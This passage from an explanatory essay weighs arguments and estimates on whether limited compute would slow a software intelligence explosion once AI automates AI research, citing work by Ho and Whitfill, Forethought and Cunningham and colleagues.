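The same spending data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on which kind of experiment matters. There are also only 27 yearly observations. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. The estimates would not change if the true fraction were a different constant, but they could be badly wrong if it changed over time.

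### The case that compute limits progress

People who expect compute to limit progress can accept that AI will make research labour abundant. They argue that most good ideas fail when tested, so a lab with many more ideas still needs chips to find out which ones work. The XSEDE projects, which published less when they received less of the compute they needed, show that such a shortage can reduce research output.

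The budget argument gives this view some numbers. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) use the return to R&D, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. If the return is above 1 and AI does all the research, each improvement in the AI researchers can bring the next one sooner. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of this return, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI.

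Those estimates assume that research effort grows in proportion to the number of AI researchers. Ho and Whitfill put compute's share of research spending at about two-thirds. If compute stays fixed and the elasticity of substitution is 1, only a third of the effect remains, and the return falls to between 0.4 and 0.6. Progress would still be faster than with human researchers alone, but it would slow over time unless the lab added chips.

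Better algorithms may also need more compute to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that pre-training efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and 1.5-fold for small ones. If the best methods help mainly at large scale, a lab that stops building larger models will eventually exhaust their benefits. But researchers may have found such methods because they were building ever-larger models, and might find different ones if compute stopped growing.

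### The case that skilled labour can get round the limit

The research organisation Forethought argues the opposite in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It argues that a lab needs experiments more than compute itself, and can run each experiment with less compute. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Skilled researchers can also design more informative tests, use smaller models and stop failing runs early.

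Forethought rejects the idea that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past decade, so the world can run fewer such experiments. If these experiments were the main limit, Forethought argues, algorithmic progress should have slowed. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that labour can't replace large experiments at all. But labs also hired many more researchers over that decade, which could have hidden a milder bottleneck.

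Estimates from manufacturing may also exaggerate the problem. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and they measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. This is weak evidence, but ability probably matters more in AI research than in a factory.

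Even so, Forethought puts the chance of an extreme acceleration at only 10 to 40 percent. It defines an extreme acceleration as a gain, within a year and without new hardware, equivalent to increasing training compute at least 100,000 times. It thinks limited compute is unlikely to prevent the early stages of an acceleration but could well stop the later ones.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that for AI research to reach a self-sustaining acceleration, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by about 15 percent. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, after the company's models had gained 16 points. That is about 9 percent per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high. They also think the gain per point is rising, so the result describes the recent past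 better than the next few years.

One suggested quick test of the bottleneck is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If progress rises in proportion to research effort, the budget of $5 billion for compute and $1 billion for researchers implies that doubling researchers would speed up progress by about 12 percent and doubling compute by about 78 percent. However, managers may just repeat the beliefs behind their budgets. A lab could get better evidence by giving randomly chosen teams ten times as much AI labour while keeping their compute for experiments the same.
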